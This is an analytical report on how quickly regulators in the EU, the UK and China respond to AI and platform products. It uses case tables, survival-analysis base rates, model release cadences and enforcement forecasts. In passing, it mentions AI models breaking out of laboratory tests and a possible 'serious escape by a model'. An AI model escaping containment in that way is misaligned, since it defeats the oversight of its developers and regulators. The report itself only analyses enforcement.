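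National authorities, the part of the system that was furthest behind in March, will have to deal with many of the smaller "undressing" apps. Some of those apps operate from outside Europe and may ignore the ban, as Clearview ignored its fines. The Commission is also still taking comments on its draft guidelines for the ban, until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

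### AI products that reached Europe late

Rules can also change a product before launch by delaying it. The table gives three well-known examples, with dates from the companies' own announcements.

| Product | First public launch | Launch in the EU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 21 March 2023, US and UK | 13 July 2023 | 114 days |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024, US and many other countries | 31 March 2025 | 154 days |
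| Meta AI | 27 September 2023, US | 20 March 2025 | 540 days |

The median gap was about five months. All of these products arrived before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were in force, so the companies were mostly responding to data protection and competition law.

The evidence that regulation caused the delay is strongest for Bard, Google's chatbot, now called Gemini. Google made it available in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU that week but had not given the regulator a detailed briefing or an assessment of the risks to people's data. Google launched a month later, after giving users more information and more control over their data, and promised the regulator a report after three months. The regulator had not opened a formal case.

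Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU because the Digital Markets Act's rules on working with rival products could weaken privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, replied that this amounted to admitting the features would disadvantage competitors. Apple offered them on Macs in the EU from October 2024. The Act's gatekeeper rules cover the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, so the law probably influenced the decision.

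It was probably not the only reason. The iPhone launch in the EU came with support for French, German, Italian and Spanish, and Apple had good reason to wait for those languages. The law hadn't changed in the meantime, so it can't have made the launch impossible. Apple also held back iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac, and European users still didn't have it a year after Americans did. The table leaves out this open (censored) case.

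Meta's explanation is the weakest of the three. When it paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts in June 2024, it said that without this data it could only offer Europeans a second-rate assistant, and so could not launch there yet. It launched Meta AI in Europe in March 2025, two months before that training began, so the missing data cannot have made a launch impossible. The first European version handled only text, though, which partly supports Meta's point that Europeans would get a worse product. The 540 days also include many months when Meta AI was available in only a few countries. Measured from its wider international launch in April 2024, the gap was 336 days.

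Companies benefit from blaming the law for a delay, since this puts pressure on lawmakers to relax the rules. They may also launch first in their home market because it is larger, or because testing in one language is cheaper. On the other hand, regulators hear about some delays only because a company explains them, and a company that decides not to launch may say nothing. These three cases are also well known because they were late. ChatGPT launched in Europe at the same time as in the US, and a fair base rate must include the many AI products that did the same.

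### China's filing system

China requires companies to file many generative AI services with the government before the public can use them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a first draft of the rules in April 2023, and the final version took effect 126 days later, on 15 August. That was about eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, compared with 32 months for the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Chinese rules are shorter than the AI Act, and the regulator didn't have to negotiate them with an elected parliament or 27 governments.

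The rules apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most public chatbots. A company using AI only internally does not have to file. Applicants first test their own service, then submit the results to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews them and passes the application to the national office.

Under guidance from February 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Acceptable answers have to comply with political censorship as well as rules on discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets, so passing the test only partly shows that a service is safe.

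The regulator publishes no average approval time, and the rules set no deadline for the safety assessment. Chinese advisers who prepare applications usually estimate several months. Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public 168 days later, on 31 August. That was 16 days after the rules took effect, so the regulator must have been reviewing the first services before then. The 168-day wait was longer than Bard's in Europe and about two weeks longer than Apple Intelligence's.

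The system has not kept many Chinese companies off the market. The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. The total passed 600 in late 2025. The regulator does not publish how many applications it rejects or how many companies give up, so the pass rate can't be calculated.

Foreign companies have found it much harder to launch AI products in China. ChatGPT is not officially available in mainland China, and Apple Intelligence was still unavailable on iPhones there a year after its US launch. Apple's delay in China was more than twice as long as its delay in the EU, although its need for a Chinese partner to supply the AI model may explain some of the difference.

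## What are the base rates when the cases are pooled?

A large GDPR dispute typically takes about four and a half years to reach a formal decision, a competition case against a big technology company a little over five, and a Digital Services Act (DSA) case about two. When a regulator uses or threatens urgent powers, products typically change within two months. The 29 dated cases support only these four medians, each based on at most twelve cases.

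### What counts, and from when

The count for each case starts at the earliest trigger that has a date, which can add years. The European Commission began investigating Intel in 2004, but Dethmers and Blondeel count from an earlier step and put the case at 103 months, which moves its start back to autumn 2000. The Grok scandal grew out of many reports in late December 2025, so its count starts with India's ultimatum on 2 January. The WhatsApp count again starts with Meta's new terms.

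A product change counts if users or business customers could notice it, and if its timing or a statement by the company or regulator links it to the case. Changes the regulator later rejected also count, because this clock measures the first response. By this rule, X changed Grok when it limited image editing to paying users, and TikTok changed its product when it added China to its privacy policy. A stricter rule would make products look slower to change.

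Four file-sharing services blocked British users after Ofcom began investigating them, and Ofcom then closed the cases, according to Bristows' *Ofcom publishes update on 11 investigations under the Online Safety Act*. Each would count as a change, though in only one country, and as a case that ended without a formal decision.

Formal decisions include fines, findings of infringement, permanent orders and commitments that an authority has made binding. Interim orders don't count. Many DSA cases are decided in parts, and the measured time ends at the first formal decision on any part. The Commission fined X in December 2025, for example, but it is still examining X's recommender systems, which choose what users see, in the case it opened in 2023. It extended that part in January 2026, when it opened the Grok investigation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the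 Digital Services Act*.

Figures in brackets in the table are months since the trigger unless marked otherwise. The table omits Character.AI and Clearview because this report has no start date for their cases.

| Case | Trigger | First product change | Formal decision | End of appeals | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: Meta, "forced consent" | May 2018 | November 2023 (65) | December 2022 (54) | Not known | Decided |
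| GDPR: Meta, US transfers | About 2013 | None visible | May 2023 (about 120) | Not known | Decided |
| GDPR: TikTok, China transfers | September 2021 | December 2022 (15) | April 2025 (43) | Pending | Finding upheld, order sent back |
| GDPR: YouTube, data access | January 2019 | None | August 2025 (79) | Not known | Decided |
| GDPR: Vanity Fair, cookies | December 2019 | None dated | November 2025 (71) | Not known | Decided |
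| GDPR: Google, Gmail adverts | 2022 | By October 2023 (10 to 21) | 2025 (over 36) | Not known | Decided |
| GDPR: FAZ and t-online | August 2021 | None | None (over 48) | – | Open when last reported |
| GDPR: KSV1870, credit scores | August 2024 | None | 2025 (under 17) | Not known | Decided |
| Competition: Google Shopping | November 2009 | September 2017 (94) | June 2017 (91) | September 2024 (178) | Closed |
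| Competition: Google Android | March 2013 | 2013 (under 10) | July 2018 (64) | July 2026 (160) | Closed |
| Competition: Intel | Autumn 2000 | None linked to the case | May 2009 (103) | October 2024 (about 288) | First decision final, second fine cut |
| Competition: Microsoft Teams | July 2020 | October 2023 (39) | September 2025 (62) | No appeal | Closed by commitments |
| Competition: Google search, US | October 2020 | None dated | August 2024 (46) | Pending | On appeal |
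| DMA: Apple | March 2024 | August 2024 (5) | April 2025 (13) | Pending | On appeal |
| DMA: Meta | March 2024 | November 2024 (8) | April 2025 (13) | Not known | Decided |
| DMA: Google Search | March 2024 | September 2026 (29) | July 2026 (28) | Not known | Decided, changes monitored |
| DSA: X | December 2023 | Due about January 2027 | December 2025 (23½, part) | Pending | Partly open |
| DSA: TikTok, feed and adverts | February 2024 | None dated | December 2025 (21½, part) | – | Partly open |
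| DSA: AliExpress | March 2024 | None dated | June 2025 (15, part) | Not known | Rest decided July 2026 (28) |
| DSA and urgent: TikTok Lite | April 2024 | April 2024 (2 days) | August 2024 (3½) | No appeal | Closed by commitments |
| DSA: Meta | April 2024 | None dated | November 2026 (31, part) | – | Partly open |
| DSA: Temu | October 2024 | None dated | May 2026 (19, part) | Not known | Partly open |
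| Urgent: ChatGPT, Italy | March 2023 | Within two weeks | November 2024 (19½) | Not known | Annulled March 2026 |
| Urgent: Replika, Italy | February 2023 | None dated | April 2025 (26) | Pending when last reported | Decided |
| Urgent: DeepSeek, Italy | January 2025 | Shut out, no exact date | None | – | Ban in force when last reported |
| Urgent: X, Grok training | August 2024 | By September 2024 (under 2) | None | – | Settled |
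| Urgent: Grok images | January 2026 | January 2026 (7 days) | None | – | Open |
| Urgent: Meta, adverts in Norway | July 2023 | November 2023 (under 4) | October 2023 (3½) | Not known | Decided |
| Urgent: Meta, AI on WhatsApp | October 2025 | March 2026 (4½) | None, interim order only | – | Open |

Appeals are known to have ended in only three cases, after roughly 13, 15 and 24 years. All three were EU competition cases, and three is too few for a median. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that companies filed more lawsuits over its cross-border inquiries, including inquiries it had only just begun.

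### Why finished cases give too short an answer

Suppose ten cases open on the same day and two end at the close of each year. After two years, the four finished cases have lasted a year and a half on average, but all ten will eventually average three years. The first average is too low because the slow cases are still open.

Regulators have many more open cases than they finish in a year. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had 87 statutory inquiries open at the end of 2025, 53 of them cross-border, according to *A Record Breaking Year*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. It concluded four large-scale inquiries that year, so the length of those four is weak evidence of how long the rest will take. The DSA sets no legal deadline for ending proceedings, according to a Commission statement quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #8*.

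The Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects for this. Medical researchers use it to measure how long patients survive after treatment, including patients who were still alive when the study ended. The formula is:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

S(t) is the share of cases still undecided t months after the trigger. The product is taken over every time up to t at which a case ended, where d is the number of cases that ended at that time and n is the number still open just before it. An open case stays in n for as long as we know it lasted, then drops out without being counted in d. The median is the first time at which S(t) is one half or less.

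DSA cases suit this method best because the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* gives the date of every opening, including those that have led to nothing. It shows 16 openings by 6 November 2026, of which the table uses the 12 from before 2026. Adding the other four would change only the first fraction, not the median.

| Months since opening | Event | Open just before (n) | Decided (d) | Still undecided, S(t) |
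|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3½ | TikTok Lite decided | 12 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 15 | AliExpress partly decided | 11 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 18 | Four pornography sites drop out, still open | – | 0 | 0.83 |
| 19 | Temu partly decided | 6 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 21½ | TikTok, feed and adverts, partly decided | 5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 23½ | X partly decided | 4 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 23½ to 31 | A third TikTok case and a second Meta case drop out, still open | – | 0 | 0.42 |
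| 31 | Meta's first case partly decided | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the first case ends, 11/12 of the cases, or 0.92, are still undecided. After the second, the estimated share is 11/12 × 10/11, or 0.83. The Commission opened the four pornography cases 18 months ago, so nobody knows whether they will last longer than Temu's 19 months, and n excludes them from Temu's row onward. The estimated share falls below one half at 23½ months, which is the median. The six decided cases averaged 19 months.

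The estimate falls to zero in the last row only because the one case left in the count by then ended. Several other cases are still open. The median is also uncertain, because with the usual margin of error, the share still undecided after 23½ months could be between about 7% and 77%.

The rule for counting partial decisions affects the pooled rate even more than the small number of cases does. Meta's case counts as decided because the Commission made some of Meta's commitments binding on 30 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. Three days after that decision, the Commission preliminarily found in the same April 2024 case that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds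 Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu also received new preliminary findings in November, six months after its fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

The Commission has settled every part of only two cases, TikTok Lite and AliExpress, which took 16 months on average. But the Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 73% of cases are still open after 28 months, so the median time to settle a whole case can't be estimated yet. The two-year figure is therefore the typical wait for a first decision on any part of a case, and a forecast about a particular feature should allow for longer.

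### The same calculation for product changes

The Commission's list doesn't record when products changed, so the eight GDPR cases are more useful here. Three of them led to a product change. The Gmail change came between 10 and 21 months after the complaint, and the table puts both it and TikTok's change at about 15 months.

| Months since trigger | Event | Unchanged just before (n) | Changed (d) | Still unchanged, S(t) |
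|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 15 | Gmail and TikTok change | 8 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 17 to 48 | KSV1870, then FAZ and t-online, drop out unchanged | – | 0 | 0.75 |
| 65 | Meta offers a choice between tracking and paying | 4 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 71 to 120 | Vanity Fair, YouTube and Meta's transfers drop out unchanged | – | 0 | 0.56 |

By this estimate, more than half of these products were still unchanged after five years, so there is no median time to first product change. The middle value of all eight durations would mostly measure how long each case had been observed. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how long exceptions stay in the rules of security software, gives the same reason for not reporting a median when the curve never reaches one half.

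Three of the five unchanged cases concerned one person's data or where Meta stores data, so they were unlikely to produce a visible change. They are included because a forecast has to cover all kinds of complaints. But all five except FAZ and t-online have been decided, and a product that hasn't changed after a decision may never change. The method treats these products like those whose cases are still open, so it probably overstates the chance of change.

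The formal decisions in the same eight cases do have a median time, 54 months. Seven cases have been decided, and the estimated share still undecided falls from 0.63 to 0.47 at that point, with the "forced consent" ruling. The median of the seven decided cases alone is also 54 months, because only one case is open and its follow-up ends near the middle of the sequence.

### Medians by type of case

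The table gives a median only if at least five cases have ended and the estimate reaches one half. The minimum of five is arbitrary, but with fewer cases, a single case can move the median by years. The numbers in brackets show how many cases had a dated ending. TikTok Lite appears in two rows because it was a DSA case in which the Commission threatened interim measures.

| Type | Cases | Formal decision, range | Median | First product change, range | Median |
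|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, no urgent order | 8 | Under 17 to about 120 months (7) | 54 months | About 15 to 65 months (3) | None |
| Competition | 5 | 46 to 103 months (5) | 64 months | Under 10 to 94 months (3) | None |
| Digital Markets Act | 3 | 13 to 28 months (3) | None | 5 to 29 months (3) | None |
| Digital Services Act | 12 | 3½ to 31 months (6) | 23½ months | 2 days (1) | None |
| Urgent powers used or threatened | 8 | 3½ to 26 months (4) | None | 2 days to 4½ months (6) | Under 2 months |

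The GDPR row covers long disputes with well-known companies. Ordinary complaints about an unanswered email close much sooner, in two to 18 months on average, depending on the country.

All five competition cases have reached a decision, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate is the same as the ordinary median. *Too much information* (2022), a paper on how long logic-solving software takes to run, explains why the two agree when no case is open. The lack of open cases is suspicious, because the Commission always has some. Dethmers and Blondeel's average of 61 months is the better base rate because it covers 11 years of abuse cases, including obscure ones. The median is close to that average, which is mildly reassuring.

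Only the urgent cases have a median time to product change, and it is under two months. Six of the eight have a dated change, and Replika has none after 26 months. DeepSeek was effectively shut out of Italy, but it is left out of the calculation because there is no exact date. Among the other seven, the estimated share without a change falls to 0.43 with the X case, where the company stopped using Europeans' posts to train Grok less than two months after the Irish authority went to court. Including DeepSeek would leave the median under two months, whatever the date of its exclusion.

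This median measures the time to the first change, even if that change proved insufficient. Meta's first offer to rival AI companies on WhatsApp didn't satisfy the Commission, and X needed a second, broader set of restrictions on Grok. Using the later changes instead would not alter the median, because Grok's came after 12 days and WhatsApp was already the slowest case. At least five of the seven products changed only in one country or region.

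### Which cases are missing

Cases become famous because of events such as a large fine or a reversal in court, so counting only famous cases can distort base rates. In the eight well-known decisions whose appeals appear in an earlier table, only two fines survived intact. Dethmers and Blondeel listed every concluded appeal against the Commission's abuse-of-dominance decisions from 2001 to 2014 and found that the company lost on all grounds in 11 of 15 at the General Court. The periods and laws differ, and Intel is one of the 11 although it later won most of its case. Even so, the famous cases make fines look much more likely to be reduced or overturned than the full list does.

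The urgent cases probably have the same bias, because an emergency order that a company ignores may never be reported. The median of under two months is also a poor guide to ordinary investigations, such as those into ChatGPT outside Italy, which led to no product change of their own.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because some companies change their products before a regulator opens a case. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026) describes giving Snap, Snapchat's owner, a final chance to fix its assessment of illegal content instead of opening a formal investigation. Ofcom acknowledges that the public often sees less of what such talks achieve. It has an interest in claiming results that are hard to check, but some are probably real, and those would be among the fastest in any table.

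The table includes only one of Ofcom's investigations, the one into X over Grok. By October 2025, Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps (Ofcom, 2025). A full British record would need to count either investigations or sites and apps, because one investigation into a company with ten sites could count as one product change or ten.

Four companies also account for 18 of the 29 cases, with six each for Meta and Google and three each for TikTok and X. The choice Meta gave users between tracking and paying appears twice, as the result of the 2018 complaint and of Norway's order. A company's habits, such as fighting regulators or offering a weak first fix, can affect all its cases, so these 29 cases contain less information than 29 cases against different companies would.

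Cases that regulators drop are the hardest to correct for. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that cases leave the sample for reasons unrelated to how they would have ended, as the survey *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) states. Dropped cases violate this assumption because regulators tend to drop weak cases and cases where the company has already changed its conduct.

Abandoned competition cases can lengthen the median time to a decision, an effect that a table of decided cases leaves out. Dethmers and Blondeel found that the Commission abandoned 14% of the cases it had formally opened, and Heim's later count was about 20%. If 14% of cases never reach a decision, the time by which half of all opened cases have been decided stays at 64 months. At 20%, it jumps to 91 months because the next-longest case is Google Shopping. The real increase would be more gradual.

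A larger sample would help with most of these problems. For example, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, describes a 2002 study in which Carpenter used data on 450 drugs to test whether the US Food and Drug Administration's review times depended on factors such as media coverage, political influence and the wealth of patient organisations. The same questions matter for AI products, but we can't answer them with 29 cases from a handful of companies.

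### How many AI failures reach a regulator at all?

Every case in the pooled table starts after someone has complained or an authority has taken an interest, and most AI failures may never reach that point. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* comes closest to a count. It samples 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, filtered from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

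The study used automated keyword searches to check each incident against nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the GDPR and the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. For example, words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence of withdrawal, and "investigation" counted as evidence of accountability.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of incidents with evidence |
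|---|---|
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system | 57.5% |
| Reporting of a serious incident, where the AI Act's rule would apply | 17.1% |
| Someone held responsible, or an investigation | 8.5% |
| Enough information to judge GDPR compliance, in the 219 incidents it covers | 7.8% |
| An assessment of the risks to people's data | 0.4% |

Depending on the measure, between about one in twelve and one in six incidents had public evidence of formal accountability. The study didn't record whether a regulator had opened a case, so neither figure measures how often that happened. The true share could be lower, because "investigation" could mean a company's own review, or higher, because regulators also work in private.

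Even if every incident with signs of accountability also ended in a withdrawal, those incidents would make up only about 15% of withdrawals. In the other 85%, companies or public bodies apparently pulled a system without any public sign of an investigation. This fits the pooled cases, where products often changed before a formal decision. It also suggests that embarrassment, customers or lawsuits drive most withdrawals more than regulators do, although keyword searches are too crude to prove it.

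The study's headline figure, that 77.1% of incidents were "non-compliant" with the AI Act's monitoring rule, needs more caution because it measures how rare monitoring was. The rule covers high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so a company that did no monitoring in 2023 was not breaking it.

The study also reports that 87.5% of the incidents caught by a company's own monitoring were at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. But the first group had only 24 incidents, and much of the difference follows from the definition, because the researchers used the way an incident came to light as part of their test for monitoring.

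The researchers excluded malicious misuse, scams and impersonation from the sample. This would probably have excluded the Grok images, which led to one of the quickest product changes in the pooled table.

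## How do these lags compare with the pace of AI releases, and what should a forecaster expect?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each released a new flagship model about every ten weeks since mid-2025. If they keep that pace, each will release about ten more before a Digital Services Act (DSA) case opened today typically reaches its first formal decision, and about 24 before a large GDPR dispute does. These counts overstate how slow regulators are, because most cases concern a company's data, its terms or a feature, and those usually outlast any one model.

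Past cases suggest roughly a one-in-ten chance that the European Commission will fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model, or bind one to change its conduct, by August 2027. A quick change to a disputed feature is much more likely, but mainly when a regulator uses or threatens urgent powers.

### How often flagships arrive

OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the release date of every model the company has opened to developers. OpenAI released seven flagships between GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with a median gap of 66 days. The median is the same if the count starts at GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and includes o3 that April.

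Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives no launch dates, but they can be inferred from the dates in older models' names and from newer models' earliest retirement dates, which appear to fall one year after launch. By these estimates, Anthropic released eight versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and September 2026, with a median gap of 70 days between releases. The date in a name can be a couple of weeks before the launch, but that would barely change the median.

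Google is harder to classify. Its developer release notes list Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and no new top model until Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. Google's chief executive had said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that it was still not out, although Google had released four of its cheaper Flash models in 106 days.

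Google then sped up. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, counts Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. But *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Neon as offering frontier-level performance at a lower cost, so not all four were flagships.

| Company and line | Period | Gaps | Shortest and longest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
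| OpenAI, GPT | August 2025 to September 2026 | 6 | 28 and 98 days | 66 days |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus | May 2025 to September 2026 | 7 | 42 and 96 days | 70 days |
| Google, top Gemini model | November 2025 to October 2026 | 2 | 93 and 236 days | Too few |
| Google, Gemini Flash | May to September 2026 | 3 | 20 and 63 days | 23 days |

The pace looks much faster if the count includes Claude Fable, another high-end line that Anthropic started in June 2026. Across Opus and Fable, Anthropic released five models in the five months to 9 November, or one about every 38 days.

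### How long a model stays available

OpenAI will shut down developers' access to GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, and to GPT-5.1 in April 2027, almost 17 months after its release. Six of the seven Claude models with a 2025 date in their names have been retired or have a retirement date. Counting the seventh as still available, the median life is about 13 months.

Google has replaced some models much sooner. Gemini 3 Pro, a preview release, lasted 111 days. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks before Google redirected developers' requests to its successor. But Google still serves its older Gemini 2.5 models to existing users.

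These dates apply to developers, who build on a named model and need time to switch. People who use a chatbot app may get a new model without choosing it. OpenAI's changelog lists five versions of the model behind ChatGPT between May and October 2026, all under the same product name.

### The lags, counted in releases

The next table divides the median lags from the pooled cases by 68 days, the midpoint between OpenAI's and Anthropic's medians. The last column divides them by about 165 days, the average of Google's two gaps between flagship releases.

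| Type of case and event | Median lag | Releases at OpenAI's or Anthropic's pace | Releases at Google's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, formal decision | 64 months | About 29 | About 12 |
| GDPR, formal decision | 54 months | About 24 | About 10 |
| DSA, first formal decision | 23½ months | About 10 | About 4 |
| Urgent powers, first product change | Under 2 months | Under 1 | Under 1 |

The table projects today's pace forward, so it doesn't describe what happened during cases that ended in 2024 or 2025. It also counts every release equally, although GPT-5.2 came out only four weeks after GPT-5.1.

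Even so, the difference in pace affects investigations. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and within ten days Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a new flagship model.

### What survives a new version

A model version that developers can use for 13 to 17 months will usually be retired before a regulator decides a case about it, if the case takes as long as the median DSA case. An order to withdraw that version would then have no effect. This problem is most serious for the AI Act, because the AI Office supervises the models themselves.

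Most of the cases so far concerned issues that outlast any single model. The Irish authority's court action against X was about which posts the company could use for training, a question that recurs with each new version of Grok. Meta's terms for WhatsApp determined which assistants people could use there, whatever model ran them.

Features also last from one model release to the next. OpenAI has released five generations of its main image model since April 2025, and all of them can edit pictures. A rule about editing photographs of real people would have applied to each one without rewording.

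Retiring a model doesn't necessarily protect the company from a fine either. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft procedural rules that would give the Commission five years to fine a provider. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

Evidence may also survive a model's retirement. Anthropic has committed to preserving its retired models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The AI Office can demand access to models for evaluation, as Wilson Sonsini notes, so it could in principle test a preserved model after customers have lost access to it.

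### The pacing problem

Scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the "pacing problem". *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) traces the idea to the sociologist William Ogburn, who argued in 1922 that technology changes faster than institutions do and that the mismatch causes social trouble.

Liu links the pacing problem to the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects, but by the time the effects are visible, people depend on it and it is hard to change. In Google Shopping, for example, the first complainant, Foundem, had closed by the time the Commission reached its decision.

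One objection is that this compares a routine event with a rare one. Car makers release new models all the time, but seat belt law doesn't fall behind, because it covers the new cars too. General laws on personal data, market power and illegal content also applied to chatbots when they arrived, and Italy cut off ChatGPT in 2023 without needing an AI law.

Liu accepts part of this, noting that a lag doesn't mean there are no rules. Liu says the problem is that the existing rules each cover a fragment and don't fit together. Liu also argues that a quick response means little if an authority sees only a few systems and misses most of them. The study of AI incidents described earlier supports this, since few of the incidents left any public sign of an investigation.

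The pacing problem is most convincing where a new product falls just outside an old law. Ofcom couldn't investigate images that people made on Grok's own website and kept to themselves, and some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers models that break out of a laboratory test. A faster investigation would not help in such cases, because the authority has no power to act until lawmakers change the law. Another approach is to slow the laboratories down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one way to do this, a cap on monthly catastrophe risk.

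### Earlier laws or faster rollouts?

Kim used a simulation to compare two ways of closing the gap: finishing a law earlier or putting it into effect faster. The model has two S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. One represents the spread of AI, which doubles about every six months at first and passes its midpoint after one year. The doubling rate is taken from the growth of computing power used in training.

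The other curve stands for the share of AI that rules cover. It reaches 10% after a lag L and 90% after a further rollout period D, so it passes its midpoint at:

midpoint = L + D/2

The "social burden" is the area between the two curves while AI is ahead. Kim sets L at 1.67 years, the time from ChatGPT's release to the AI Act's entry into force. D is two years, the time the Act originally allowed before most of its rules applied.

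Taking a year off L cuts the burden by 64.2%, compared with 30.3% for taking a year off D, which halves the rollout. Kim concludes that governments should issue preliminary rules or guidelines early instead of waiting for a flawless law.

The two-to-one result follows largely from the formula, because cutting a year from L moves the midpoint by a full year, while cutting a year from D moves it by only six months. Even an instant rollout would reduce the burden in the model by only about half. Kim acknowledges that the model rests on theoretical assumptions and that its figures show a tendency, not a prediction.

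L also does not measure how late lawmakers start. The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out, so a shorter L would have required lawmakers to finish sooner. The model leaves out enforcement, so a law counts in full once its duties apply, even if nobody checks whether companies obey.

The equations are more useful for judging a postponement. The EU has moved most high-risk duties to December 2027. If that date marks the end of the rollout, D rises from two years to about three years and four months, and the burden grows by about 45%. That figure overstates the effect because other parts of the Act started on time.

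### Will the Commission fine or bind an AI provider by 2 August 2027?

For this forecast, "bind" means an order to correct, restrict or withdraw a model, or commitments that the Commission has made compulsory. A request for information doesn't count.

The simplest method assumes that a case has the same chance of ending in every month. If half of all cases are still open after m months, a quarter are open after 2m and an eighth after 3m. The chance that a case has ended after t months is therefore:

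P = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

No AI Act case has ended, so the median m has to be an assumption. Thirty months is reasonable. It is longer than the DSA median because the AI Office is new to this work, and much shorter than the competition median because the Commission doesn't have to prove dominance. The first requests in August 2026 come about 11 months before 2 August 2027, which gives a probability of 1 − 2^(−11/30), or about 22%.

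This figure falls to 17% because more than three months have passed without a public decision and only eight remain. The formula assumes a constant rate, so the time already spent does not make a decision more likely in the remaining months. If the AI Office drops the same share of cases as the Commission does in competition law (14% to 20%), the figure falls further, to about 14%.

The constant rate is also too high for the early months, because a regulator needs time to gather evidence and hear the company. With the DSA median, the formula predicts that 28% of DSA cases end within 11 months, but only one of the 12 opened before 2026 (8%) did. Procedure may add to the delay here, since the rules on how companies see the evidence against them were still a draft in October. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative, and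 a regulator that prefers talks may take longer to reach a formal decision.

Other considerations raise the estimate. A decision against any provider would count, and the AI Office questioned more than 30 companies. As Euronews reported, the Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. If each case independently had an 8% chance of ending in a decision, the chance of at least one would be 15%, but the cases aren't independent because the same small office handles both.

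Regulators also have shorter routes. The Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer a request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares another route under the AI Act to the commitments procedure in competition law, and the quickest DSA case ended in commitments after 3½ months.

Together, these points support an estimate of about 10%, though anything from 5% to 20% would be defensible. A formal accusation against a provider, or another serious escape by a model, would be a good reason to raise the estimate.

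Published forecasts are of little help in checking this. Before the August requests, traders on Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, a small play-money market, gave a 63% chance of formal action against a frontier laboratory in 2026. But a formal request for information counts as enforcement action in that market, so the August requests probably satisfy it. In Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025), forecasters gave a 15.5% chance that an American court would order a payment of at least $100 million over AI training data before 2026. Neither question covers a fine or binding order under the AI Act.

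### Will a company change a feature within 60 days?

Suppose regulators in several countries start looking into one feature of an AI product, and a forecaster has to predict whether users will notice a change linked to that pressure within 60 days. A weak first change counts, as it did in the pooled cases.

In eight of the pooled cases, an authority used or threatened urgent powers. Four of those products are known to have changed within 60 days (ChatGPT in Italy, TikTok Lite, Grok's image editing and X's use of posts for training), and DeepSeek in Italy probably did too. None of the products in the other 21 cases is known to have changed that fast.

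Zero out of 21 doesn't mean that a quick change is impossible. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one success and one failure to the record. It gives 1/23, or about 4%, for cases without urgent powers, and 5/10, or 50%, for cases with them. If U is the chance that at least one authority uses or threatens such powers, the starting estimate is:

P = 0.5 × U + 0.04 × (1 − U)

In one invented example, a chatbot lets people make sexual images of their classmates, and ministers in three countries demand action. Regulators are very likely to use urgent powers, so U might be 0.9 and P is about 45%. In another invented example, five data protection authorities ask how a company trained its model on personal data. U might be 0.1, and P is about 9%.

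Five factors then move the estimate up or down.

| Factor | A quick change is more likely if | A quick change is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | An authority can block the service or go to court at once | Authorities can only ask questions for now |
| Clarity of the harm | Anyone can see it, as with Grok's images | Specialists disagree, as over WhatsApp's fees |
| Cost of the change | The feature is new or minor, as with TikTok Lite's rewards | It earns a lot, as with Meta's tracking for adverts |
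| Local establishment | The company has no EU base but wants the market | One lead authority must act first, or the company needs no local users |
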